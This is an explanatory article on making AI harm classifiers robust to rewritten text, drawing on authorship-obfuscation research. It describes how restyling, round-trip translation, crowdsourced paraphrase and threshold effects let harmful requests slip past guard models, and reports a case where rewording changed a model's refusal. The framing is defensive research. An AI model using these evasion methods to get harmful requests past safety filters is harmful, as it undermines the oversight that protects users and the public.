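# Making harm classifiers robust to rewritten text: lessons from authorship obfuscation

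## How classifiers identify authors and how they detect harm

A harm classifier is a model that decides whether a text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use one as an input filter, which screens requests before the chatbot's language model answers them, and often use a second to check the answers. The verdict should depend on what a text says. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's house is the same request whether it is written in formal English, in slang or as a poem, or put through translation software, so a classifier that blocks one version and passes another has made an error.

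Restyling is any rewriting that changes a text's wording but keeps its content, and a rewriter is the person or program that does it. Researchers in stylometry, which identifies authors by their style, have had to account for rewriters since the 2000s. The field began with literary and historical disputes. Its classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays published anonymously in the late 18th century to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve was disputed, and most studies attribute them to James Madison. In 2013, analysts compared the most common words and four-character sequences in a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, with those in J. K. Rowling's books. They concluded that she had written it under a pseudonym, which she then confirmed.

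### From text to vector

A stylometric classifier is a program that infers who wrote a text, or what kind of writer did, from measurable features of style. It starts by counting those features. One widely used set, Writeprints-Static, has 557 features. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) created it in *Adversarial Stylometry* by cutting down a larger, slower system called Writeprints.

| What the program counts | Features |
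|---|---|
| Function words | 403 |
| Common two- and three-letter sequences | 59 |
| Single letters | 26 |
| Parts of speech | 22 |
| Special characters | 21 |
| Digits | 10 |
| Punctuation marks | 8 |
| Total words, average word length, short words | 3 |
| Total characters, shares of digits and capitals | 3 |
| Words that occur only once or twice | 2 |

Function words, such as "is" and "that", serve grammar and carry little meaning of their own. They make up almost three quarters of the list because they appear in every text, whatever its subject, and writers use them at fairly steady personal rates. Sentence length is not on the list. Brennan and colleagues included it in a rival set of nine simple measurements that did much worse, and the comparisons collected in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) also rank it well below single words and short character sequences.

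The counts, most of them converted to rates so that long and short texts are comparable, are listed in a fixed order to form the feature vector. The classifier receives only this vector, which omits much of the information in the text. The documentation of *writeprints-static*, a software package that reproduces the feature set, uses as its first two examples "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same five words in reverse order. Most of the 557 numbers in the vector are identical for the two.

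The next step is training. The programmer collects texts by known authors, turns each into a vector $x_i$ with its author's name $y_i$ attached, and lets an algorithm adjust the classifier's internal settings $\theta$ until its answers $f_\theta(x_i)$ match the names as closely as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for each wrong answer. Several algorithms will do. Brennan and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between one author's points and another's. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, fed the same features to a random forest, a set of 50 decision trees that vote. They trained it on 80 posts from each of 15 bloggers and tested it on another 20 from each. It named the right blogger 76.7%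 of the time, where guessing would have managed 6.7%.

A made-up case with two authors and three features shows where the weakness lies. Suppose only Ann or Bea could have written an anonymous 200-word note, and the classifier counts "which", "but" and commas per 100 words. It picks the author whose average rates are closer to the note's, measuring distance as the sum of the squared differences. The note contains "which" three times, "but" twice and eleven commas.

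| | "which" | "but" | Commas | Distance to Ann | Distance to Bea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's average | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | | |
| Bea's average | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | | |
| Note as written | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| One "which" becomes "that" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Two become "that" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

The classifier attributes the original note to Ann. After one substitution, Ann and Bea tie, and after a second, the classifier attributes the note to Bea, although no reader would notice either change.

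With 557 features, a single word counts for much less, so real classifiers are somewhat sturdier than the one in the example above. Brennan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the *Federalist Papers* in which 14 changes per 1,000 words switched the attribution from Madison to Alexander Hamilton, a rate not very different from the example's two changes in 200 words. That analysis altered the numbers in the vectors and did not establish whether anyone could write the corresponding sentences. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, tested real text in a scenario based on a lawsuit in which a games company, Machine Zone, tried to unmask the author of a hostile review on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. Wang examined what would have happened if the company had tried stylometry instead, using 17 writers from a research collection as stand-ins for the employees,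 with about 6,500 words from each. A classifier that counted only function words ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18, against 0.06 for a random guess. Wang then used software to translate the stand-in review into German and back, which changed a handful of words and moved the true author down to third place.

### Naming an author and hiding one

Authorship attribution means choosing the author from a list of candidates, as in all the cases so far. It gets harder as the list grows. Wang's survey reports accuracy above 90% with 50 candidates and somewhat over 20% with 100,000, which is still far above chance. Attribution also assumes that the real author is on the list, which is often false. The classifier choosing between Ann and Bea would have named one of them even if Carol had written the note.

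Authorship verification does not make that assumption. The task is to decide whether two texts, or a text and a set of samples, have the same author. A verifier typically computes how similar the texts are and accepts the claimed author if the similarity passes a threshold. *A scalable authorship verification method for different languages, genres and topics* (2016) describes a system with one fixed threshold for each of five languages. In this respect, verification is closer to harm detection, which also produces a yes-or-no decision using a threshold that someone has to choose.

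Wang estimates that both tasks need several thousand words of known writing per candidate and at least several hundred words of the disputed text, preferably in the same genre, since people write differently in emails and in essays. Most requests to a chatbot are much shorter than that.

A rewriter can try to defeat a stylometric classifier by obfuscation or by imitation. Obfuscation is rewriting a text so that nobody can identify its author. Imitation, which Brennan and colleagues also call framing, is rewriting it so that the classifier attributes it to a particular other person. Both must preserve the text's meaning, a property that authorship researchers call soundness. If $y$ is the true author and $x'$ the vector of the rewritten text, obfuscation needs only $f_\theta(x') \neq y$, whereas imitation needs $f_\theta(x')$ to equal one chosen name. The two aims are equivalent when there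 are only two candidates, because a note no longer attributed to Ann is attributed to Bea, but with fifty candidates imitation is harder. Untrained volunteers did well at both in Brennan and colleagues' experiments, though *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) judged the effect overstated because the original study had no control group.

Whistleblowing is the reason most often given for disguising one's writing style. Brennan and colleagues imagine Alice, who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at her firm and hides her internet address. Her employer, Bob, has about 100 staff and a file of reports and emails from each, which is enough to train a program to recognise her writing. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former spokesman for WikiLeaks, wrote that such a program would have shown that the same two people were behind all of the organisation's press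 releases and correspondence. But fraudsters have the same reasons to hide. An American writer produced the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus", which was presented as a Syrian woman's diary. Investigators exposed it by other means, and stylometric analysis later found a strong match between the blog and the writer's own prose. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt study the problem from the investigator's side in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*.

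Researchers in this literature sympathize with different sides, so they use different terms. Zhai and colleagues call whoever tries to identify the author the "attacker" and the person disguising their writing the "defender". People who build harm classifiers usually call the person who rewrites the text the "attacker". The term "rewriter" avoids this confusion.

### Verdicts on harm

A harm classifier learns in the same way as a stylometric one, and the formula above describes it too, with the labels $y_i$ now "harmful" and "harmless". Unlike stylometric classifiers, modern harm classifiers rarely start from a fixed list of features. Most are language models, which develop their own internal representation of a text during training.

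HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, is a typical small harm classifier. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (*HaloGuard 2.0*, 2026) trained it on 584,575 chatbot answers, about a third of them labelled unsafe. As the chatbot produces an answer, HaloGuard gives a score between 0 and 1 after each token (a word or piece of a word) for how likely the answer so far is to be unsafe. The developers set thresholds to turn these scores into decisions. HaloGuard stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. Other systems have simpler rules. In the tests reported in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the guard Shieldstral scored each social media post against ten types of harm and passed it if all ten scores were below 0.5.

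At any threshold, a classifier can wrongly flag harmless texts or miss harmful ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and the miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful texts it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false positive rate, and raising it does the reverse. Changes to the training data can produce the same trade-off. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding unsafe answers to match, the guard's false positive rate halved, but the share of harm it caught fell by 17 percentage points.

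These rates describe a classifier on a particular collection of texts and can change considerably on another. With the same thresholds, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in one standard test set and 30.1% in another, while its false positive rate stayed near 5% in both. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that a threshold chosen on a sample of past messages does not guarantee the same false positive rate in use. Their method does give a guarantee, but only if new messages are statistically like the old ones, a condition that restyled text can easily break.

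Even a small false positive rate also produces many false alarms, because most traffic is harmless. In one of Bista and colleagues' tests on phishing email, 2% of messages were harmful. At that proportion, a classifier with a 5% false positive rate that checks 10,000 messages wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, more than twice the 200 harmful ones it could catch. Developers therefore set thresholds high, which leaves a rewriter less to do. Restyling only has to bring a harmful request's score from just above the threshold to just below it, as the second "that" did for Ann.

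A verdict with a high score can also be wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared the scores of several guards with how often the guards were right, and found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate, was prone to wrong verdicts at more than 90% confidence.

HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard are guard models, which are language models that serve as harm classifiers for another model's inputs, outputs or actions. Many of the guard models in use in 2026 are small and dedicated to this task. This line of models began with Llama Guard (2023), a general model of 7 billion parameters with extra training on safety labels in six categories (*Opir*, 2026). Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples, and Qwen3Guard, two years later, on 1.19 million (*TRACE*, 2026). Developers can instead prompt a large general model to classify the text. For example, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*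 (2026) prompts a model to act as a safety judge, apply a one-paragraph policy, and give a one-sentence reason and a score from 0 to 5. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems and found that the two approaches caught harm about equally well in plainly worded requests. The best dedicated guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests, taking 0.19 seconds each, and the best prompted model caught 93.5%, taking 0.72 seconds each, both with almost no false alarms. Some developers train a small classifier, or probe, on the internal activity of the chatbot's own model instead of on the text, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describe. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, caught 93.1% of harmful passages this way, compared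 with 72.7% for a large model reading the text.

It is harder to tell what these systems have learned than how well they score. Training favours any feature that separates the labels, and surface features often do so quite well. Waibl and colleagues tested dedicated detectors on harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safeguards. The median detector flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for prompted general models. Lenin and colleagues saw false alarms over "coke" meaning the drink and "kill the lights".

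Lenin and colleagues also ran into a problem closer to stylometry. To teach their guard to read answers properly, they gave it pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe. In an early version, the two answers in each pair came from different language models. The guard's accuracy on pairs it had not trained on rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six standard tests rose by only 0.16 points out of 100. They attributed part of that gap to writing style, because the guard could get the pairs right by recognising which model had written which answer. In the next version, they had the same model write both answers.

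## Deciding what the classifier must ignore, and how far the comparison holds

The paired answers in HaloGuard's early training data differed in style as well as in safety. To make a classifier robust to restyling, developers have to separate these two kinds of difference. The simplest way is to treat a text $x$ as a meaning $m$ expressed in a style $s$, so that restyling changes only $s$.

A stylometric classifier reads the author from $s$. Suppose that $k$ authors are equally likely to have written a text, and that a rewriter removes every trace of personal style, so that the result $x'$ would look the same whoever wrote the original. Then $P(x' \mid a)$ is the same for every author $a$, and Bayes' rule gives

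$$P(a \mid x') = \frac{P(x' \mid a)\cdot\frac{1}{k}}{\sum_b P(x' \mid b)\cdot\frac{1}{k}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Even the best possible classifier is now guessing. More training data would not help, because the text no longer contains the information. (Real authors also give themselves away by their choice of subject, which obfuscation leaves in place.)

Harm depends mainly on the meaning $m$. If a policy assigns each meaning a label $h(m)$, a classifier that recovers $m$ and applies $h$ will give the same label in every style. A harm classifier that survives restyling is therefore possible, even though no stylometric classifier can survive perfect obfuscation. It also means that a harm classifier whose label changes under restyling was relying on the style $s$, which is fixable in principle.

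Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define the requirement formally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if an irrelevant attribute had the value $z$, with all else fixed. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$. Here, $z$ is the style.

### Style as a shortcut

Such a classifier can exist, but training may not find it. Training can easily produce a classifier that relies on style as a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

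In a made-up collection of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, 900 of the harmful texts and 100 of the harmless ones are blunt. One rule flags every blunt text. Another judges the content, which is harder, and gets 85% of texts right whatever their style. Both rules are tested on ordinary texts from the collection, and again after someone has politely reworded all the harmful texts.

| | Flag bluntness | Read content |
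|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test: harmful texts caught | 90% | 85% |
| Ordinary test: harmless texts flagged | 10% | 15% |
| Restyled test: harmful texts caught | 0% | 85% |
| Restyled test: harmless texts flagged | 10% | 15% |

Training minimises errors on the collection, so it favours bluntness even when the algorithm is given both cues. If the two cues err independently, bluntness is more likely to be right whenever they disagree, so the most accurate combination gives exactly the same verdicts as bluntness alone. The ordinary test does not reveal the problem, because it shares the collection's bias.

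Veitch and colleagues derive a check that needs no rewritten texts. When style and label are linked only because of how the texts were selected, as here, an invariant classifier must flag blunt and polite texts at the same rate within each label. The bluntness rule fails because it flags every blunt harmful text and no polite harmful ones. A classifier can pass this check without being invariant, and the right check changes if style and label are linked differently.

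Real training data have similar biases. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that labeling texts "benign" or "malicious" does not show a model what malicious intent is. Collections of attacks are full of stock phrases and contain few harmless texts that look like attacks, so a model incurs no penalty for rejecting anything that looks like one. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked what a chatbot's model learned as they trained it to refuse harmful requests. In roughly the first 40 training steps, refusal became tied to the template, the fixed formatting around a user's message. Over the next 60, it became tied to sensitive words such as "exploit". By then the model's reward was almost at its maximum, which left little signal for learning about intent.

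*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports results close to the made-up case for probes trained on a language model's internal activity. The probes scored above 98% in ordinary tests, but caught only between 0% and 43% of harmful requests in two collections they had not trained on. New collections differ in subject as well as style, so this result alone does not prove that style was to blame. A further experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes passed only 21% to 37% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then reworded the same requests without changing their content, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%.

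Removing a shortcut after training may be difficult, because the same internal features can carry both the shortcut and information the classifier needs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) classed 14 of the 50 most important features in a classifier of malicious prompts as shortcuts tied to particular datasets, although the share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Uniformly removing the directions that identified a dataset redistributed the errors without reducing them overall.

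### Where meaning and style do not separate

For some policies, harm lies partly in $s$, not only in $m$ as the argument so far assumes. Researchers also disagree about what style is. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) contrasts an older definition, how the sense is expressed, with a data-driven one, whatever distinguishes one collection of texts from texts in general. By the second definition, toxicity is itself a style, and software can remove it as it might remove formality. In *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023), human raters judged toxicity and content separately, and their instructions allowed "idiot" to become "person" without counting as a change of content. A classifier that ignored that rewrite would be wrong, because the insult is gone. Other texts are harmful because of what they assert. *DetoxLLM* (2024) describes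 inputs that its software cannot make non-toxic without changing their meaning, and the software attaches a warning when it rewrites one.

Satire and fiction raise the same difficulty. A racist speech may be harmful as a post and harmless when spoken by a character the story mocks, but working instructions for a weapon are just as useful to a reader when a character recites them. The builder therefore has to decide for each policy which changes count as only stylistic. A workable test is to have people apply the policy afresh to the rewritten text. If they would change the label, the classifier should be allowed to change its output. By this test, a classifier for dangerous instructions should ignore dialect, register, verse and spelling, while one for harassment should ignore far fewer features. Veitch and colleagues also allow for this case by including a part of the text that style affects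 and that in turn affects the label. A fully invariant classifier can't use that part, so it loses some accuracy.

### Intent that the text does not contain

A locksmith and a burglar can send the same question about a lock, word for word. If one in ten people who send it mean harm, a classifier that reads only the text must either miss that person or wrongly flag the other nine. A stylometric classifier faces a similar limit when obfuscation is perfect.

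*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that wording can determine whether a model refuses. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse requests with harmful intent, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began with a plain "Tell me how to". OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 to judge whether its own answer would make a harmful act materially easier, instead of judging the user's intent. The decision then rests on something the developer can inspect, because whether an answer contains dangerous detail doesn't depend on what the user had in mind.

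In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. They wrote benign, malicious and dual-use versions of 115 tasks, where the dual-use version could serve either purpose, and tested 20 chatbot models on five wordings of each dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the tasks, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the answers were mixed for 25%. The 25% probably overstates the effect of style, because most of the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers even to an identical request.

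The malicious versions in that collection make the bad purpose clear. A rewriter who leaves the purpose out changes $m$ and gives the classifier less information. Failing for lack of that information is different from being misled by slang, and a test that mixes the two failures will overstate the effect of style.

### What the classifier can read

The existence argument also requires the classifier to recover the meaning $m$. A small classifier may not understand an obscure language, a cipher or a long chain of allusions that the chatbot's larger model handles easily. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, a filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs substantially faster than the model.

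However, someone rewriting a harmful request has to keep its meaning recoverable, a constraint that someone hiding authorship can escape. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* describes software that recast political speeches in another politician's style and turned "because i do care" into "because they don't care". That rewrite destroys the sentence's meaning but may still hide its author. A harmful request garbled that badly would get a useless answer. The chatbot's model has to be able to work out what the user wants, so a classifier that understands as much as the model has the same information available. Authorship results obtained with rewrites that destroy meaning therefore probably make the outlook for harm classifiers seem worse than it is, at least when the classifier is about as capable as the model it protects.

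### Reading harmful intent from tone

Tommi Gröndahl and N. Asokan's review, *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, found no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace independent of content, the kind an author's habits are supposed to leave. Research on deception is the nearest evidence on whether bad intentions show in writing style, perhaps as evasiveness or urgency, as some classifier builders may hope.

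Studies had reported many cues to deception, but these contradicted one another. Five studies linked deception to frequent use of "I" and similar pronouns, and four linked it to infrequent use. In conference calls with investors, deceptive chief executives used more words of hesitation, while deceptive finance chiefs used more words of certainty. Fake hotel reviews contained extra positive words when they praised a hotel and extra negative words when they attacked it. These words reflect the writers' message rather than the strain of lying. Gröndahl and Asokan recommended instead using data about the author's behaviour and comparing the content of texts, for instance by checking claims against known facts or looking for the same message posted in many places. They thought detecting an intention to deceive from text alone might be impossible in principle.

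Later work mostly supports them. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people argue for statements and report whether they believed them, which separates lying from being wrong. In two German collections and one English one, none of the usual cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception. Classifiers that did well on older collections performed near chance on these.

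In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pool results from 25 years of research and estimate a more favourable average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that accuracy probably comes from a shortcut. A quarter of the reports they examined used genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid crowdworkers, so a classifier could succeed by telling the two groups of writers apart, much as HaloGuard could tell two models apart. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical classifiers, but the search for studies ended in March 2025, so the comparison includes no recent models.

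If harmful intent behaves like deception, a classifier that infers it from tone will do well on the dataset it was trained on and poorly elsewhere. Its training labels will also be doubtful. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people relying on intuition detect deception barely better than chance. Annotators who guess a stranger's intent from one message may do no better.

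The failure of stylistic cues to deception casts no doubt on harm classifiers that rely on content. Deception is a mismatch between a text and its author's beliefs, which the text need not reveal, whereas most harmful requests have to name what the requester wants. Velutharambath and colleagues also studied people with nothing to lose by lying, and higher stakes may produce clearer cues. Cues sometimes carry over between datasets, too. In Loconte and colleagues' analysis, testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by no more than 4.7 percentage points on average, although some classifiers fell to chance. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) found that patterns derived from predictive words carried over to new reviews in the same domain.

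A company that screens one kind of message on one platform might therefore find tone useful as weak evidence about people who don't try to disguise it. But tone is the easiest thing for a writer to disguise, because the request works just as well in a different tone.

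## Rewriting by people, translation software and simple rules

A writer can disguise much more than tone without knowing anything about the classifier. Authorship researchers began with people, translation software and programs that follow fixed rules, none of which query the classifier to see whether a change has worked. These rewriters are also the easiest to include in a test.

### Fourteen changes per thousand words

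In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) worked out what James Madison would have had to change to hide his part in the twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. They ranked the words in 65 papers known to be by Madison or Hamilton by how well each word distinguishes the two men's writing. They fitted a decision tree, noted the word at its root (the most informative one), deleted that word and fitted the tree again. The threshold rate at each root determined how many times the writer would have to add or remove the word.

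Their first list included rare words such as "wished", and after all the adjustments half of the disputed papers were still attributed to Madison. They then kept only words that at least one of the two authors used more than about once per thousand words. That left 35 words, and adjusting the top 14 was enough. The plan for paper 49, which is 3,849 words long, had 42 changes, including raising "upon" from zero uses to six, cutting "on" from 16 to seven and adding seven uses of "to". The twelve papers averaged 14.2 changes per 1,000 words, ranging from 10.9 to 19.5.

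Kacmarcik and Gamon tested the changes on five support vector machines, each using a list of words from an earlier study of the papers. After the changes, all five attributed every disputed paper to Hamilton. Confidence in Madison fell by 99% for a classifier that used only "upon", "our" and "are", but by 75% for one that used 70 words.

These changes altered only the word counts. Adding six uses of "upon" to the papers themselves would mean writing sentences around them, which would change the counts of other words. The figure of 14 therefore measures how sensitive the classifiers were, not how much work the rewriting would have taken Madison.

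The changes were also shallow. Kacmarcik and Gamon used unmasking, in which an analyst trains a classifier to tell two sets of writing apart, removes the features it relies on most, and repeats. If one person wrote both sets, only a few superficial features separate them, and accuracy drops quickly once those are removed. Accuracy dropped this way when they compared Madison's known papers with the altered ones. Adjusting all 35 words, which took 25.1 changes per 1,000 words of text, made the drop less pronounced.

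### Untrained writers

Brennan and colleagues asked people to disguise their writing style. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each participant submitted at least 6,500 words of their existing formal writing, such as essays and reports. They then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while hiding their style, with no advice on how to do it. Finally, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and imitated his style in a third-person description of their own day, also about 500 words long. The work took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus a two-dollar bonus for following the guidelines. The researchers also had texts from 12 unpaid volunteers from earlier work.

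They tested three classifiers. One was the support vector machine with the 557 Writeprints-Static features. Another was a neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple numerical units) that received only nine measurements, among them average sentence length and syllables per word. The last looked at the author's choice among synonyms. It ignored the 319 most common English words, which are the ones Writeprints-Static depends on most, and gave each candidate author a score

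$$\sum_w n_w s_w$$

where $w$ runs over the words that the disputed text shares with the candidate's known writing, $n_w$ is how often they share the word and $s_w$ is the number of synonyms it has. A shared word with many synonyms counts for more because the writer passed over more alternatives. In one illustration, the word "verdant" settles the attribution.

On ordinary text, the Writeprints-Static classifier did best, with roughly 80% accuracy for 40 candidate authors. The synonym-based classifier was also very effective, and the neural network was between 25% and 63% accurate, depending on the number of candidates. On the passages that hid the writer's style, the neural network and the synonym-based classifier did no better than guessing. Writeprints-Static also lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance.

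Imitation also worked. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though Writeprints-Static generally did so about half as often as the other two. Brennan and Greenstadt's smaller first version of the experiment, in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, had success rates of 68% to 91% with writers who spent 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

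In these results, high accuracy on ordinary text did not mean that a classifier was hard to fool. The synonym-based classifier was far more accurate than the neural network on normal writing, but it was just as easy to mislead into naming McCarthy as the author. In the first study, the most accurate classifier on ordinary text was Signature, a free program that compares word lengths, letters and punctuation. It was right between 91.5% and 100% of the time with two to five candidates, but on disguised passages it beat chance only when there were two.

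Many of the writers told the researchers that they had "dumbed down" their prose by using shorter sentences and fewer descriptive words. Words and sentences were measurably shorter in both tasks, so the disguised texts were easier to read than the originals. The imitations also contained more verbs and personal pronouns, although the pronouns probably come from the instruction to write in the third person. These changes are crude, but they affect many features at once, and most of the neural network's nine measurements depend directly on the length of words and sentences.

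People who disguise their writing without guidance seem to shift towards plainer prose, so a collection of their texts covers only a small part of the styles a harm classifier will be used on. A tester who also wants legalese or florid prose has to ask for it.

### The missing control group

The disguised passages described a neighbourhood, whereas the known samples were school essays and work reports. Brennan and colleagues measured accuracy on undisguised writing by holding back parts of those same samples. A classifier could do well on the held-back parts partly by recognising a writer's favourite subject, but this would not help with the neighbourhood descriptions, whether or not the writer disguised them.

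*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* separates the two effects. The researchers first reran the analysis on the original texts and found the same collapse. They then collected new writing in 2019. All participants described their neighbourhood, and each was randomly assigned to get no further instruction, to hide their style or to imitate McCarthy. The researchers also used Google's translation software to translate the undisguised essays out of English and back. The results below are for the Writeprints-Static classifier with ten candidates, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

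| Text | Correct author named |
|---|---|
| Written normally | 36.6% |
| Written normally, then translated into German, Japanese and English | 28.9% |
| Written normally, then translated into German and English | 26.5% |
| Written normally, then translated into Japanese and English | 23.6% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% |
| Hiding the writer's style | 14.0% |

The first row is surprising. On the original texts, the same kind of classifier had picked the right author out of 40 about 82% of the time. Here it picked the right author out of only ten 37% of the time, even though these people weren't disguising their writing. Much of the drop in accuracy that the 2012 study attributed to disguise came from the new subject and kind of document. Disguise still removed more than half of the remaining accuracy, and with 20 candidates it reduced accuracy to 4.3%, slightly below the 5% expected from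 guessing.

I would not lean on the exact order of the rows, since each group had only between 17 and 27 writers.

 The original experiment had found imitation the more damaging strategy for this classifier, and the repeat found the reverse.

A test of a harm classifier needs the same kind of control. Suppose a guard model misses 20% of harmful requests restyled by paid writers. If it also misses 15% of the requests that the same writers write plainly on the same subjects, restyling accounts for only five of those 20 points. The other 15 are ordinary failures on unfamiliar text, which training on more styles may do little to fix.

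### Translation there and back

Round-trip translation translates a text into another language and back, in the hope that the software will replace the writer's habits with its own. Brennan and colleagues tried it on passages from the 12 earlier volunteers. They now also gave the nine measurements to a support vector machine. These are the results with Google's software.

| Route | Synonym-based | Nine measurements, support vector machine | Nine measurements, neural network |
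|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 84.5% | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| Through German | 80.5% | 50.1% | 58.7% |
| Through Japanese | 84.8% | 46.0% | 44.4% |
| Through German, then Japanese | 75% | similar to Japanese | similar to Japanese |

Translating passages into Japanese and back barely affected the synonym-based classifier, which people had reduced to guessing. Translation probably preserves most of the distinctive nouns and adjectives but rearranges the sentences around them, and the nine measurements capture sentence shape. A second reason is that the translated passages kept their original subject, and with it much of their vocabulary, whereas the people had written about something new. This makes the comparison between people and software less fair than it looks.

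Brennan and colleagues concluded that translation was not an effective disguise, partly because it distorted the meaning. In one of their examples, a sentence from *The Road*, "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", was translated through German and Japanese and back into English. The result began "You are dead, that there always is set". A simpler sentence, about people passing through a city at noon, kept its meaning but was hardly disguised.

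The first of those sentences shows why testers have to read their rewrites. A threat classifier might well flag a message that begins "You are dead". Counting that as a failure to ignore style would be unfair, because the translation has changed what the message appears to mean.

This verdict on translation is dated, because the software of 2012 was statistical and built its output from phrase patterns counted in existing translations. Google switched to neural networks in 2016. The replication's researchers read their translated essays and found that the meaning generally survived, and that drastic changes were rare and often began with a misspelling or an odd phrase in the original. Among the exceptions, a woman from a town where the grocery store was five minutes' walk from her house became a woman who "came from her house 5 minutes from her house". Some short sentences came back word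 for word, and the misspelling "optomistic" survived translation into German and back, which could identify a writer who always spells it that way. Even so, translating through Japanese lowered attribution accuracy almost as much as imitation did, with no human effort. Wang also describes a 2022 experiment in which neural round-trip translation hid the author and preserved content better than two leading rule-based obfuscators.

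### Strangers at twelve cents a review

None of these experiments had a person rewrite an existing text while keeping its content, as someone restyling a harmful request would. Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014) come closest in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*. They took Yelp reviews, averaging 149 words, and tried to match five anonymous reviews by each of 40 people to 95 signed reviews by the same person. Their classifier used only three-letter sequences and pairs of adjacent parts of speech, which worked much better than the whole Writeprints feature set. The whole set matched only 52.5% correctly, probably because so many features added noise when there was so little text.

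The researchers then paid Mechanical Turk workers about 12 cents per rewrite to put the 200 anonymous reviews into their own words, keeping the meaning and leaving proper names unchanged. Five workers rewrote each review, and the researchers accepted 882 of the 1,000 rewrites, rejecting those that were unfaithful, meaningless, the wrong length or too close to the original. Other workers compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and rated them 4.29 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning.

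Rewriting the reviews reduced correct matches from 95% to 55% among 40 candidates, and from 77.5% to 10% among 1,000. Most rewriters kept the order of the review and made simple changes sentence by sentence, swapping in synonyms, moving the subject and verb, or turning active sentences into passive ones.

The 55% is still far above the 2.5% expected from guessing. Some of it may reflect content, since three-letter sequences pick up the names of restaurants and dishes, and the rewriters were told to keep names. Pool size also matters, because a correct match weakened by rewriting is more likely to be outscored when there are 999 other candidates than when there are 39. A harm classifier usually chooses between two labels, so the result for the smaller pool is the better guide to how much rewriting might reduce its accuracy.

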